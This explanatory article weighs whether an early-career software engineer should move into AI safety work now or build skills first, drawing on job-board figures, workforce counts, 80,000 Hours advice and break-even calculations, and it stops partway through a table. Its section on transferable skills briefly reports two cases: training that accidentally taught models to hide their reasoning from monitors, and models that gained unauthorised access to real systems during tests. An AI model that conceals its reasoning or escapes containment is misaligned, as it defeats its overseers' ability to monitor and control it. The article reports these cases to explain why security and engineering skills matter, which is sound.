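# Moving from a software engineering job into AI safety or non-profit work

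## The choice an engineer faces and the field they would join

AI safety is the research, engineering, policy and support work done to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The field is young and small, and much of its daily work is programming. Early-career software engineers who want to contribute to AI safety or other non-profit work have to decide whether to move now, build more skill in industry first, or help from their current job.

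Someone facing this choice might be a backend engineer with three years in industry, some savings, and no experience training machine learning models. They keep the server side of a commercial product running (databases, queues, the interfaces that other programs call). They have come to think that advanced AI could do great damage, and they want their work to help prevent it.

The engineer could keep their job and study machine learning in the evenings, which is the smallest change. They could also resign or cut their hours and spend some months retraining through self-study, a degree or a mentored programme. A third option is to apply to safety organisations now as a backend engineer, without retraining. Or they could apply to a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These companies pay about as well as large technology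 firms, but people worried about AI disagree over whether working there helps.

Two more options do not involve doing AI safety work. An engineer can earn to give, which means keeping a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income, or write software for a non-profit working on another problem, such as preventing pandemics. Small non-profits often have only one or two engineers, who handle everything from the data to the website, so a generalist may fit in quickly.

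An engineer can combine several of these options, such as applying for jobs before resigning, or donating while staying in their current job to study. Resigning without an offer is much harder to undo, but waiting also has a downside if the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years.

### Who employs engineers, and for what

Frontier AI companies run safety, security and policy teams inside much larger workforces. Independent research non-profits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of models that might act against their operators. Governments have also set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities host research groups. Policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study how states and companies should manage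 AI.

The best public evidence on what these employers want comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) analyses the AI safety and security jobs that appeared there between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each job with the main skills it requires. They tagged 43% of the postings with research, 21% with software engineering and 19% with information security.

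| Employer | Postings | Wanting software engineering | Most wanted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 39% | Information security (49%) |
| Non-profits, including policy groups | 440 | At least 10% | Research (47%) |
| Government and public bodies | 386 | 24% | Policy (55%) |
| Universities | 229 | At least 10% | Research (86%) |

The figures for non-profits and universities are minimums, because Zurek gives only the share of their postings that wanted software engineering together with research.

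Of the 758 postings that listed software engineering as a skill, 253 came from six AI companies, so an engineer who rules those companies out on principle rules out a third of the advertised software jobs. The government figure depends heavily on the UK institute, which accounted for 71 of the 91 public-sector software postings. Only about 12% of postings at other public bodies listed the skill. Just under half of the software postings also listed research skills, which the backend engineer doesn't yet have.

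These numbers are counts of advertisements, so they are a rough guide to jobs. More than half of the postings came from organisations that Zurek did not categorise, many of them small companies. Some employers hire without advertising, and one posting can lead to several hires. The staff of 80,000 Hours choose which jobs to list, so the sample reflects their view of what is useful.

Research engineers build and run a research team's code and experiments, and often contribute to the research. Some work on training and querying large models efficiently. Others fine-tune a model to test a hypothesis about its behaviour, and employers tend to test knowledge of machine learning when they hire for that work. Infrastructure work is closer to the backend engineer's current job. It covers computing clusters, data pipelines, and the interfaces people use to rate a model's answers.

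Security engineers protect models and research results from theft, or test what an attacker could do with an AI system. Governments also hire for this work. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job for a senior specialist in cyber offence at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a salary of $121,785 to $187,093 a year.

Engineers can also move further from code. Technical policy staff turn knowledge of evaluations, chips or security into standards and advice for officials. Operations staff handle the budgets, contracts, hiring and internal systems that let an organisation grow. Field-builders, such as BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recruit and train newcomers. Field-building also includes some software jobs, like the web product lead role that 80,000 Hours advertised on the same *Opportunities Board* in May 2026.

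Three years of experience appears to put the engineer in a reasonable position. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that most of the AI roles on the organisation's job board were for people with either one to four or five to nine years of experience, and that few were entry-level. The average number of postings per month rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, though part of that growth may come from staff getting better at finding jobs. Staff also suspect that the board understates demand for very experienced people, because organisations often recruit them privately.

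### How many people work in the field

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. A more detailed count from September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable estimate for 2022 was 400.

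That count rests on a list of 115 organisations, with headcounts estimated largely from their websites, and people in the field soon found errors in both directions. The list gave 10 technical staff for a Berkeley research centre that had about 18. It gave 25 for a Cambridge institute where perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. The method also misses many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. The true figure for 2025 was probably above 1,100, possibly by several hundred. A review of published material in April 2026 found no reliable figure for that year.

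Even after a generous upward correction, the field is tiny compared with the industry it studies. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that US employers have posted about 1.6 million AI development jobs since 2010.

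Team size may matter more to an engineer than the size of the field. About three quarters of the organisations in the 2025 count had ten people or fewer working on safety. Someone who joins one of these may have few other engineers to learn from, unlike at a large software company.

### 80,000 Hours and its influence

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its two founders started it in 2011, when they were about to leave Oxford and unsure what to do with their own careers. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. The organisation strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years, but since about 2015 it has favoured working on problems directly. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in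 early 2025 it shifted most of its effort to AI.

Engineers weighing this move will meet its advice at nearly every step. It publishes career guides, interviews people in the field, advises applicants one to one, runs the job board and introduces some candidates to employers. It writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who like to approach doing good analytically, a description that fits many software engineers. By early 2026, over 10 million people had read its website and its advisers had spoken to more than 7,500 people.

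Over 3,000 people have told the organisation that they changed their career plans significantly because of it. This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence that the advice was right, since people who were pleased with a change are more likely to report it, and a change of plan doesn't show how much good the new job did.

The organisation also has close ties to the employers it describes. When 80,000 Hours became independent of its parent group in 2025, the board members it announced included a deputy director at the UK's AI Security Institute and a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. These ties give the advisers unusually good information about what employers want, but make them less independent of those employers than a university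 careers office would be.

80,000 Hours' advice has become more urgent. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an episode of the organisation's podcast, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) recalls that she used to answer "maybe" when listeners asked whether to switch to AI safety, and now urges them to do it. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours still advises readers to weigh an early move against the value of building skills. A contractor about to join the staff gave an older caution in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, arguing that most people's best options lie outside organisations that identify with effective altruism, where 80,000 Hours' advisers may not see them.

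### Career capital, personal fit and fellowships

Many of the terms used to discuss this decision come from the same guide. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later, and divides it into five parts.

- **Skills.** The backend engineer knows how to keep a system running when thousands of people use it at once.
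- **Connections.** A former teammate who now works at a safety organisation can tell them what the job involves and when a post is about to open.
- **Credentials.** These include anything that proves ability to a stranger. For a programmer that may be public code on GitHub, the site where developers share their work.
- **Character.** Colleagues and incentives shape it. An engineer whose team writes honest accounts of the outages it caused will probably pick up the habit, and a team that hides them teaches something else.
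- **Runway.** This is how long a person could live comfortably without income. If the engineer has saved $36,000 and can live on $3,000 a month, they have a year.

The components build at different speeds, but someone can sometimes add to the first three quickly, as the guide's main software example shows. Daniel Ziegler could program when he left college and wanted to do safety research. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to enter the field. He then spent six weeks with a housemate studying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. They read 20 to 30 papers and practised implementing the core algorithms, and OpenAI's safety team hired him as a research engineer. This is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it happened when the field was much smaller, before Amodei left to co-found Anthropic in 2021.

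Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job in the long run, compared with others likely to take it. Two engineers with identical CVs can differ widely in fit. Research engineering would probably suit the one who is happy to spend weeks on an experiment that may show nothing, and infrastructure would probably suit the one who works best when the specification is clear and the system has to stay up.

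80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* estimates a person's expected impact by multiplying the average impact of a job by their fit for it. Suppose an average research engineer does 100 units of good and an average infrastructure engineer does 70. Someone who would be half as productive as the average research engineer, but average at infrastructure, would do 50 units of good in the first job and 70 in the second. To support its emphasis on fit, the guide cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the top tenth of performers made about half of the contributions. Luck explains some of that spread, as the guide acknowledges, and a study of eminent people may exaggerate the differences among ordinary engineers.

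A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually funded programme in which newcomers do AI safety work under a mentor. The backend engineer might spend three months building software that runs a model through thousands of test tasks, and leave with working code and a reference from someone in the field. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that admit people from outside the usual academic and company routes. Most state that applicants don't need a doctorate or machine learning publications, and several are specifically for people changing careers. A few, such as a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, expect far more than three years of experience. Most programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, so an engineer who misses a deadline may wait six months or more for the next one.

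## When building skills first is worth the delay

A backend engineer who stays in industry for a fourth or fifth year would probably become better at safety work, but would do none of it in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile only if they improve more than they would have in a safety job and have enough useful years left to make up for the ones they gave up.

### Three mistakes in the career guide

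The 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours warns against neglecting your skills, taking a slow route to the skills you want, and waiting too long to do anything useful.

Kate, for example, joined a non-profit straight from university without first building her skills, and soon found that she couldn't advance much further there. She moved to the corporate sector for several years, and thinks she would have got further if she had started in it. Leaders of non-profits often recommend working in the corporate sector first. An engineer could also find it hard to advance at a safety organisation with ten staff.

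The guide cites research on age and output to show how much people can improve. Average earnings in the US peak at around age 50 and grow by about 127% between 25 and 55. Output peaks at around 30 in theoretical physics and pure mathematics, around 40 in chemistry and psychology, and around 50 in history and medicine. Founders of software start-ups are 40 on average, and across industries a 50-year-old founder is about twice as likely to succeed as a 30-year-old.

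This is good evidence that people get much better at their work over decades, but weaker evidence for spending the early years outside the target field. Most mathematicians who peak at 30 spent their twenties doing mathematics, so the same curve could support entering the target field as early as possible. Earnings also rise with seniority and bargaining power, which may add nothing to the good a person does. AI safety is also a young field, and the guide acknowledges in a footnote that people reach the front of a brand-new field faster because there is less expertise to acquire.

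Lauren Kuhns took a slow route, going from a psychology master's in Amsterdam into a doctorate despite her doubts. She left academia when she finished and found that the degree did little to help her get the jobs she wanted. Rashida Polk, who had been a nurse for eight years, entered pandemic policy through a fellowship and was working on congressional hearings within two years. The guide recommends asking people a few steps ahead in the target field what would help most over the next year. To check whether prestige is the draw, it suggests asking whether you would still take the job if you could never tell anyone you had done it. A backend engineer who moves to a more famous company to do the same work would probably fail that test.

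To show the risk of waiting too long, the guide compares two years at a non-profit with two years at Deloitte, a professional services firm, followed by a move to the non-profit. The Deloitte route makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior post. Otherwise the person has given up two years of useful work without a benefit to make up for it. They may also end up behind, because the non-profit would have taught them about the problem and introduced them to others working on it. The same comparison largely applies to an engineer choosing between a large software company and a safety organisation.

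### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours gave different advice in its early years, when it told people who were unsure of their path to build flexible career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials they could use in many jobs. The 2017 edition of its book, *80,000 Hours*, ranked careers partly by flexibility, along with direct impact and the growth of the field.

By December 2017, staff at 80,000 Hours thought the advice had gone wrong. *Our mistakes*, the organisation's public record of its errors, explains that some engaged readers had focused on consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups, which staff thought were rarely the best early options for people focused on its top problems. Someone who already knows which problem they want to work on usually gains more from narrow career capital, which is useful in only a few jobs. The backend engineer builds flexible capital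 by keeping a payments system running, and would build narrow capital by writing the software that runs safety tests on a model.

80,000 Hours staff also argued for hurrying because, in some of the paths they recommended, a suitable recruit today was worth much more than the same recruit a few years later. The rate at which this value fell with delay, called the discount rate, seemed to be rising. A year later, 80,000 Hours admitted that it should have been more sceptical of the discount rates in its survey of employers. It had given too little thought to the senior staff time that new recruits absorb. It kept its core advice, but its evidence for this reason to hurry was weaker than it had first suggested.

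Meanwhile, the old article stayed online. *Towards better EA career advice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that newcomers to the website would still read that they should build broad, flexible skills, while the changed view was in an annual report. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the article had continued to misrepresent its position and said it should have added a warning a year earlier.

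*Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020) describes people who could have worked on AI policy at a top think tank but wondered about going to PwC, a professional services firm, first. Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the think tank was better even for career capital. He had once turned down a finance job to run 80,000 Hours without considering career capital, and believes that, by luck, he gained more of it that way. He says that knowing the concept might have led him in the wrong direction. He is a founder judging his own success, but his account shows how easily people can assume that the conventional job teaches more.

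In a 2023 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez and Alex Lawsen discussed common career mistakes, including feeling that you have to work directly on AI immediately. Three years later, the emphasis had changed again, and Rodriguez was urging listeners to switch to AI safety.

80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, another part of the 2026 guide, recommends looking beyond famous employers to small, growing organisations, and suggests that useful work can be the fastest way to learn. One of its examples is Bilal Chughtai, who left a cosmology doctorate after a week. He took a job to improve his programming, studied machine learning on the side, and after several fellowships joined Google DeepMind to research how AI models work internally. The guide presents this as a story about avoiding an unnecessary degree, but Chughtai did build skills first, and he left the job when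 he had a better way to learn.

### Richard Ngo's case for starting elsewhere

Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital. He thought the movement overrated graduates who went straight to its organisations. Jobs at those organisations had high status, partly because the people giving out money and advice worked there.

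His argument depends on assumptions, which he labels as such. He assumes that people often become influential through their networks, credentials and reputation as much as through skill. He also assumes that the most important skills transfer, so that someone who has led one team can usually lead another. He thinks people's early work is worth much less than their later work, partly because new graduates cost money and take up a supervisor's time. Ngo guessed that new graduates take six months to two years to become a net benefit to their employer, but called the guess "very uninformed".

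He also believed that almost all of the best mentors were outside the movement. Employers would benefit from the delay too, because a candidate with a track record is easier to judge and an experienced recruit needs less supervision. He thought someone who came back with real expertise might be more than ten times as valuable as they had been as a new graduate, but he was very uncertain about that figure and offered no measurements.

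One worry was that others would have filled the jobs by the time people came back. Ngo predicted that the number of jobs would keep growing fairly fast, and the AI safety workforce did nearly triple between 2022 and 2025.

In a comment on *The career and the community*, an 80,000 Hours employee suggested asking which option would leave you further ahead in your target field in five to ten years, and said that in the organisation's experience, narrow career capital was more often the better choice. The employee also worried that readers would stop applying for jobs they could already get, when applying takes little effort compared with the benefit of finding out that you are ready. Ngo replied that he also considered a top think tank an excellent first job, but was concerned that few jobs are both prestigious and relevant, and that most graduates can't get them.

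Unlike a new graduate, the backend engineer has spent three years in industry. They have already learned to work in a team and need less supervision, so they have some of the gains Ngo describes. Another two years would be worth the delay only if they taught the engineer something new. Ngo was also thinking about what the movement would need in 10 to 20 years, which is longer than many people in AI safety now expect to have.

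### How large the gain has to be

A simple calculation shows how much the engineer would have to gain. Suppose they expect their work on AI safety to matter for T more years, which is their time horizon. If they start now and do one unit of good a year, they do T units in total. If they first spend d years building skills, they have T − d years left, and do 1 + g units in each of them, where g is the extra productivity that the delay bought. The delay pays if

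(T − d) × (1 + g) > T

which is the same as

g > d / (T − d).

| Time horizon | Gain needed for a one-year delay | Gain needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 200% |
| 5 years | 25% | 67% |
| 10 years | 11% | 25% |
| 20 years | 5% | 11% |

On a five-year horizon, a second year of delay is much harder to make up for than the first, because it leaves only three years to recover the two lost. Even a modest improvement justifies two years of preparation if the horizon is 20 years.

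The guide gives an example with a five-year horizon. Spending one year building skills that raise productivity by 30% for the next four produces the equivalent of 5.2 years of work at the original pace, compared with 5 years without the delay, a gain of about ten weeks.

The advantage of waiting can disappear if the engineer would also have learned something in the safety job. Suppose one year in that job makes them 10% more productive from then on. Starting now gives 1 unit in the first year and 1.1 in each of the next four, or 5.4, which beats the 5.2 from waiting. The 30% gain from building skills first is only 20 percentage points more than the gain from the safety job, and the engineer needed 25 to break even. So g should count only the gain they would not also have made on the direct path.

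80,000 Hours once made a related error in the opposite direction when it estimated the value of getting people into important jobs sooner. It did not properly account for the career capital those people would have gained in the meantime.

Ordinary experience rarely produces gains this large. According to US data cited in the guide, earnings grow by about 3.3% a year between the ages of 25 and 34. If productivity grew at that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only over a horizon of more than 31 years, even if the safety job taught nothing. Earnings are a poor measure of usefulness in a new field, but the gap is wide enough that another year of the same backend work looks like a bad choice over most horizons.

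According to the guide, people who finish college earn around 50% more than high school graduates. Four years of study for a 50% gain pays off only over a horizon of more than 12 years. The final year alone looks better. One economist cited in the guide's notes estimates that it raises earnings by about 30%, largely because employers value the completed degree. The same could be true of a machine learning qualification for an engineer, with most of the benefit coming from having something to show an employer.

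If Ngo's tenfold guess were right, a two-year delay would be worth it on any horizon longer than about two and a quarter years. His guess and the earnings data differ so much because they describe different kinds of gain. Getting a little better at a job you already do might add a few per cent to your usefulness, while learning to do a job you couldn't do before can multiply it. The next section covers which skills have that effect for software engineers.

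The formula assumes that the engineer can get a safety job now. If no safety organisation would hire them yet, they give up little or no safety work by preparing for a year, so almost any gain justifies it. They can apply to find out whether one would. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* similarly argues that many paths don't require a doctorate, so starting one before checking whether you can go straight in looks like a mistake.

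The formula also counts every year equally. The guide suggests that the most consequential moments may come when companies deploy very advanced systems or governments sign important treaties, and that people should be in a good position before then. Suppose the last of the engineer's five years matters five times as much as each of the others. Starting now gives 9 units of impact and waiting a year leaves 8, so the gain needed to justify the delay falls from 25% to 12.5%.

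Early work might matter more instead, because each additional person makes a bigger difference while the field is small. If each year were worth 20% less than the one before, the engineer would need a gain of about 42%. Field-builders have another reason to hurry, because the people they recruit can recruit others. For alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, the total amount done before AI reaches human level matters most, according to the guide.

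### When the horizon is uncertain

Nobody knows how long their work on AI safety will matter, so an engineer has to consider several horizons at once. Suppose they put a 40% chance on three years, 30% on ten and 30% on 25. If they start now, they can expect 11.7 useful years:

0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 11.7

A one-year delay reduces this to 10.7 years, so they need a gain of 1/10.7, or about 9%, to break even. After a two-year delay, they need a gain of about 21%.

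The result is lower than the 50% gain that the three-year case, the most likely one, would need on its own. The longer cases affect the result more because a one-year delay takes away one year of work in every case, while the benefit grows with the number of years left. The 25-year case has only a 30% probability but accounts for about two thirds of the years in which the engineer would use their new skills.

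Giving extra weight to the short case weakens this effect. Some people argue that work matters more if powerful AI arrives soon, because the world will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on the problem. If each year in the three-year case counts five times as much, the gain needed to justify a delay rises to about 19% for one year and about 46% for two. At a weight of about nine, a one-year delay would require the same 25% gain as on a fixed five-year horizon.

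Scenarios with short timelines may not deserve so much extra weight. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) challenge the assumption that people can do more good by focusing on these scenarios, and argue that career decisions should also account for what a particular person can add. A newcomer may not be able to add much in time. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* works through a similar calculation for a student and gives only a modest value to rushing into research under short timelines, because the student starts behind the people they would be competing with.

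The long cases also have little influence if the gain wears off. In the calculation so far, someone who waits a year stays more productive for up to 24 years. A colleague who went straight into safety work would probably catch up long before that. If the advantage disappears after five years, the engineer needs a gain of about 26% to justify a one-year delay, even with the original probabilities and no extra weight on the short case. That is almost the same as on a fixed five-year horizon.

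A software engineer's familiarity with one company's tools is unlikely to help for 25 years, and a colleague can learn most engineering skills on the job. A reputation or a strong professional network may last longer.

### Which forecasts to plan for

In an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in May 2026, Todd describes three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years. This leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job a person can do on a computer, by about 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop yielding improvements fairly soon and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

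Todd was shocked when he visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026. Many of the people he thought had the best forecasting records gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. People at frontier AI companies can see their tools improving before outsiders can, but they also have commercial reasons to believe in fast progress.

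The pace of recent progress is a reason to take these forecasts seriously. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI systems can handle doubles roughly every four to four and a half months.

Other forecasters expect AGI to take much longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with outstanding forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Under the survey's demanding definition, an AI system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating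 progress.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Automated AI research could arrive years before AI that meets the institute's standard, and a person's safety work won't necessarily stop mattering at either date. An engineer might become less useful sooner if AI systems take over their kind of work, or remain useful afterwards if people still need to monitor and control those systems.

Even so, for a short delay, the choice of forecast matters less than one might expect. An engineer who mostly believes the people at AI companies might put 70% on a horizon of three years, 20% on ten and 10% on 25. They would need a gain of about 18% to justify a one-year delay. An engineer who gives more weight to the slower forecasts might put 10%, 30% and 60% on the same horizons, and would need a gain of about 6%. For a two-year delay, the required gains are 43% and 12%. These figures assume that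 the gain lasts. If it fades, it would have to be larger at the start to justify waiting.

Todd argues that people should also consider their career stage. A student who started a degree in 2026 might not graduate before AGI arrives in the fastest scenario, and could do little about it. Someone who spends ten years rising through government might become 10 or even 100 times more able to help. Younger people can therefore reasonably plan for the medium scenario, even though they may be too late. People who are already established have less room to improve, so they can focus more on the fastest scenario. Todd thinks most people should plan for something a little longer than the fastest scenario, while acting with more urgency than they would have ten years ago.

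The backend engineer is somewhere between the student and the established official. They can already write and run production software, which a small safety team might use immediately, but they also have most of their career ahead of them. Todd's figure of 10 to 100 times, however, is a rough guess about influence in government, where authority comes with rank. Two more years of software work are unlikely to bring a comparable gain unless they lead to a job with much more responsibility.

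### The risk of never leaving

All of these calculations assume that the engineer leaves industry as planned, but the engineer might stay. A higher salary can lead to a larger mortgage, and colleagues who don't care about AI safety can make it seem less pressing. The career guide warns that people who disconnect from the work they planned to do can lose sight of their original intentions. Ngo argues for working elsewhere, but he also calls this a serious concern.

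Suppose waiting adds a 10% chance that the engineer never moves to safety work, beyond the chance that they would leave the field if they started now. For the delay to be worthwhile, the gains from building skills in the other 90% of cases have to make up for that loss.

| Time horizon | Gain needed for a one-year delay, with no drift | With a 10% chance of never moving | With a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
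| 5 years | 25% | 39% | 56% |
| 20 years | 5% | 17% | 32% |
| Uncertain (40% on 3 years, 30% on 10, 30% on 25) | 9% | 21% | 37% |

Drift weakens the argument for waiting most when the horizon is long, because the engineer could lose more years. It also overturns the guide's example, because a year spent becoming 30% more productive for the next four is no longer worthwhile once the added chance of never moving reaches about 4%. These figures count someone who stays in industry as contributing nothing, which is too harsh, since they can still help in other ways.

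The guide has no estimate of how often people drift. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of Harvard's graduates go into consulting, finance, law or tech, and mentions a Dutch journalist, Simon van Teutem, who calls the first three a "Bermuda triangle of talent". The Harvard figure covers only where graduates start, so it doesn't show how many intended to leave and failed to. The organisation has also worked with many people who learned a lot in such jobs and then switched to something more meaningful, but people who lose interest in switching have little reason to contact a careers adviser.

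Just over 20 people came to the first talk by the founders of 80,000 Hours, in 2011, and about six later made fairly big changes to their careers, according to Wiblin and colleagues. One pledged to give away everything she earned above roughly £25,000, stayed involved with the group, and years later became a senior administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. People can evidently keep such intentions for years. But nobody recorded what the others had planned to do, so we can't calculate a rate of drift from this group either.

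Without better data, the engineer has to judge the risk of never making the move from their own history and circumstances. Someone who has already postponed it twice has reason to assume a higher risk. The guide suggests staying involved in small ways during a delay, by attending conferences, volunteering or donating 1% of income. It would also help the engineer to write down a leaving date and what they want to learn before then. If they reach that date having mostly repeated the previous year's work, the delay is probably no longer worthwhile.

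## Which industry skills carry over to safety work

A backend engineer already has much of the skill set that an infrastructure or security team at a safety organisation needs. Another year in the same job would improve those skills a little, but would teach almost nothing about designing an experiment or choosing a research question. A year of machine learning engineering would teach more of these research skills. AI coding systems now do much of the routine work in both jobs, so it is harder than it used to be to predict from a job title what an engineer will learn in a year.

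### Advice to engineers from 2018 to 2022

In 2018, Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, wrote an early guide to this move for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*. It divided engineering jobs on safety teams into two groups. Some required no machine learning, and someone who could pass a Google software interview might be ready to apply immediately. OpenAI's safety team, for example, wanted a software engineer to build interfaces that let people help train a model. The other jobs required experience implementing and debugging machine learning algorithms. Olsson expected this to take at least 200 hours to learn, which is five weeks full time or about six months at eight hours a week.

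Ryan Carey, a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave similar advice in 2019 in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*. He thought someone interested in AI had a fair chance of getting a research engineer job at a top industry lab after a couple of years at Google, or at a top academic lab after a couple of years at a less prestigious company. He told people who couldn't yet reproduce a published paper or get an internship to consider going further in ordinary machine learning engineering first.

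Two years later, the advice became more encouraging. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones (2021) argued that a shortage of engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, where he worked. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had made it possible to run safety experiments on a fairly capable system, and those experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Jones thought engineers should apply if they could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. Ought (2022), an AI research organisation, extended his argument to designers, product managers and others who build software products.

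In its 2022 review of software engineering careers, 80,000 Hours called it a myth that engineers need a machine learning background to work on AI safety. It recommended learning about distributed systems, numerical systems or security. The review acknowledges Jones's help and uses nearly the same test as he did, so it is not independent support for his view. Jones was also recruiting for his employer, so he had a reason to encourage applications.

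Just over half of the software jobs later posted on the 80,000 Hours job board did not list research skills, which supports the main claim. The advice to learn security looks even better supported, because security was the skill AI companies wanted most.

Carey's "fair chance" is probably the most outdated of these claims. By late 2025, hiring managers were telling MATS Research, which runs one of the field's main fellowships, that they mostly wanted people who needed little supervision. Two years at a famous company don't show that someone can work that way. Jones had also been looking for "great" engineers, a standard that is hard to apply to yourself. He told a reader that he and several colleagues in the field had tried to define great software engineering and failed because so much of it is tacit. One self-taught web programmer commented under his article that they had spent four frustrating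 years looking for a way into the field.

### Production code, infrastructure and security

Working on production code teaches engineers to find the relevant part of a project written by many people and change it without breaking the rest. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research considered this skill essential and often missing in candidates. They suggested giving fellows access to large codebases, so fellowships probably teach the skill less well than an industry job does. The managers also wanted people who could judge how long a piece of code has to last, since a script for one afternoon's experiment needs less care than a data pipeline that a team will use for years.

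A problem at Anthropic shows how ordinary software faults can affect safety. Many models reason in text before they answer, and people can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model may learn to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that some training runs had accidentally done this. Staff traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software behind the training environments, and found other faults caused by messy code that had built up over time. In April 2026 they stopped making changes to the environments for about a month and overhauled the software. An engineer who has cleaned up a neglected payments system would recognise much of that work, but would also need to know enough machine learning to see why the fault was dangerous.

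Distributed systems spread one job across many computers. Backend engineers learn about them when they have to keep a database consistent across several machines, or keep a service running after one fails. Training a large model raises similar problems on clusters of specialised chips. Jones thought that applicants mostly lacked experience with distributed systems and with numerical systems, which do large amounts of arithmetic quickly and accurately. He saw machine learning as less of an obstacle, and estimated that someone who already knew the basic mathematics could learn it in the equivalent of a few months' full-time work. The new recruit who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

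This skill is valuable partly because experiments are expensive. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2022 that one experiment on a very large model could cost millions of dollars. It cited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who argued that the company's systems researcher could easily make such an experiment at least 10% more efficient. On a $5 million experiment, a 10% saving is worth $500,000, more than most engineers earn in a year. Backend engineers learn more of this skill on larger systems, so someone who schedules work across thousands of machines is much better prepared than someone who maintains a small company's booking system.

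Security is useful to more employers than either of these, because organisations that test models also need to keep them contained. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's test environment. Preventing this mostly means isolating machines, blocking network traffic and checking both before each test. Many backend engineers have done some of this work, but few have done it against a capable system that is actively searching for a way out. Another year of backend work would build this skill only if it included security, so an engineer may have to ask for a transfer.

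### Management, experiment design and research taste

Engineers usually learn to manage by leading a project or supervising one or two junior colleagues. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) recommends looking for small management jobs at growing organisations, where people get responsibility sooner. MATS Research reports growing demand, especially in governance and policy, for people who coordinate research and manage projects across organisations. Planning, hiring and giving feedback probably carry over well from a software team, but judging whether research is going well probably doesn't, because a software manager can usually check whether the product works.

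Experiment design is harder to learn in a backend job, where faulty code usually fails a test or stops a page from loading. A machine learning program can run without an error and still produce a slightly worse model because of a bug, an unlucky random starting point or a bad idea. Machine learning engineers learn to tell these causes apart by testing on an easy problem first, comparing the result with a simple baseline, and repeating the run several times. Research teams need this skill from anyone who runs their experiments.

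Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and know when to drop them. The people MATS Research interviewed saw it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Product companies offer little practice, because someone else has usually decided what the team should improve. Engineers are more likely to learn it by working with a good researcher and seeing several projects through, including some that fail.

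The table compares what each kind of job is likely to add for the backend engineer. It is a judgement based on these accounts, since nobody appears to have measured the difference.

| Skill | Another year of backend work | A year of machine learning engineering | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | Some, mainly on an unfamiliar system | Some | Frontier AI companies |
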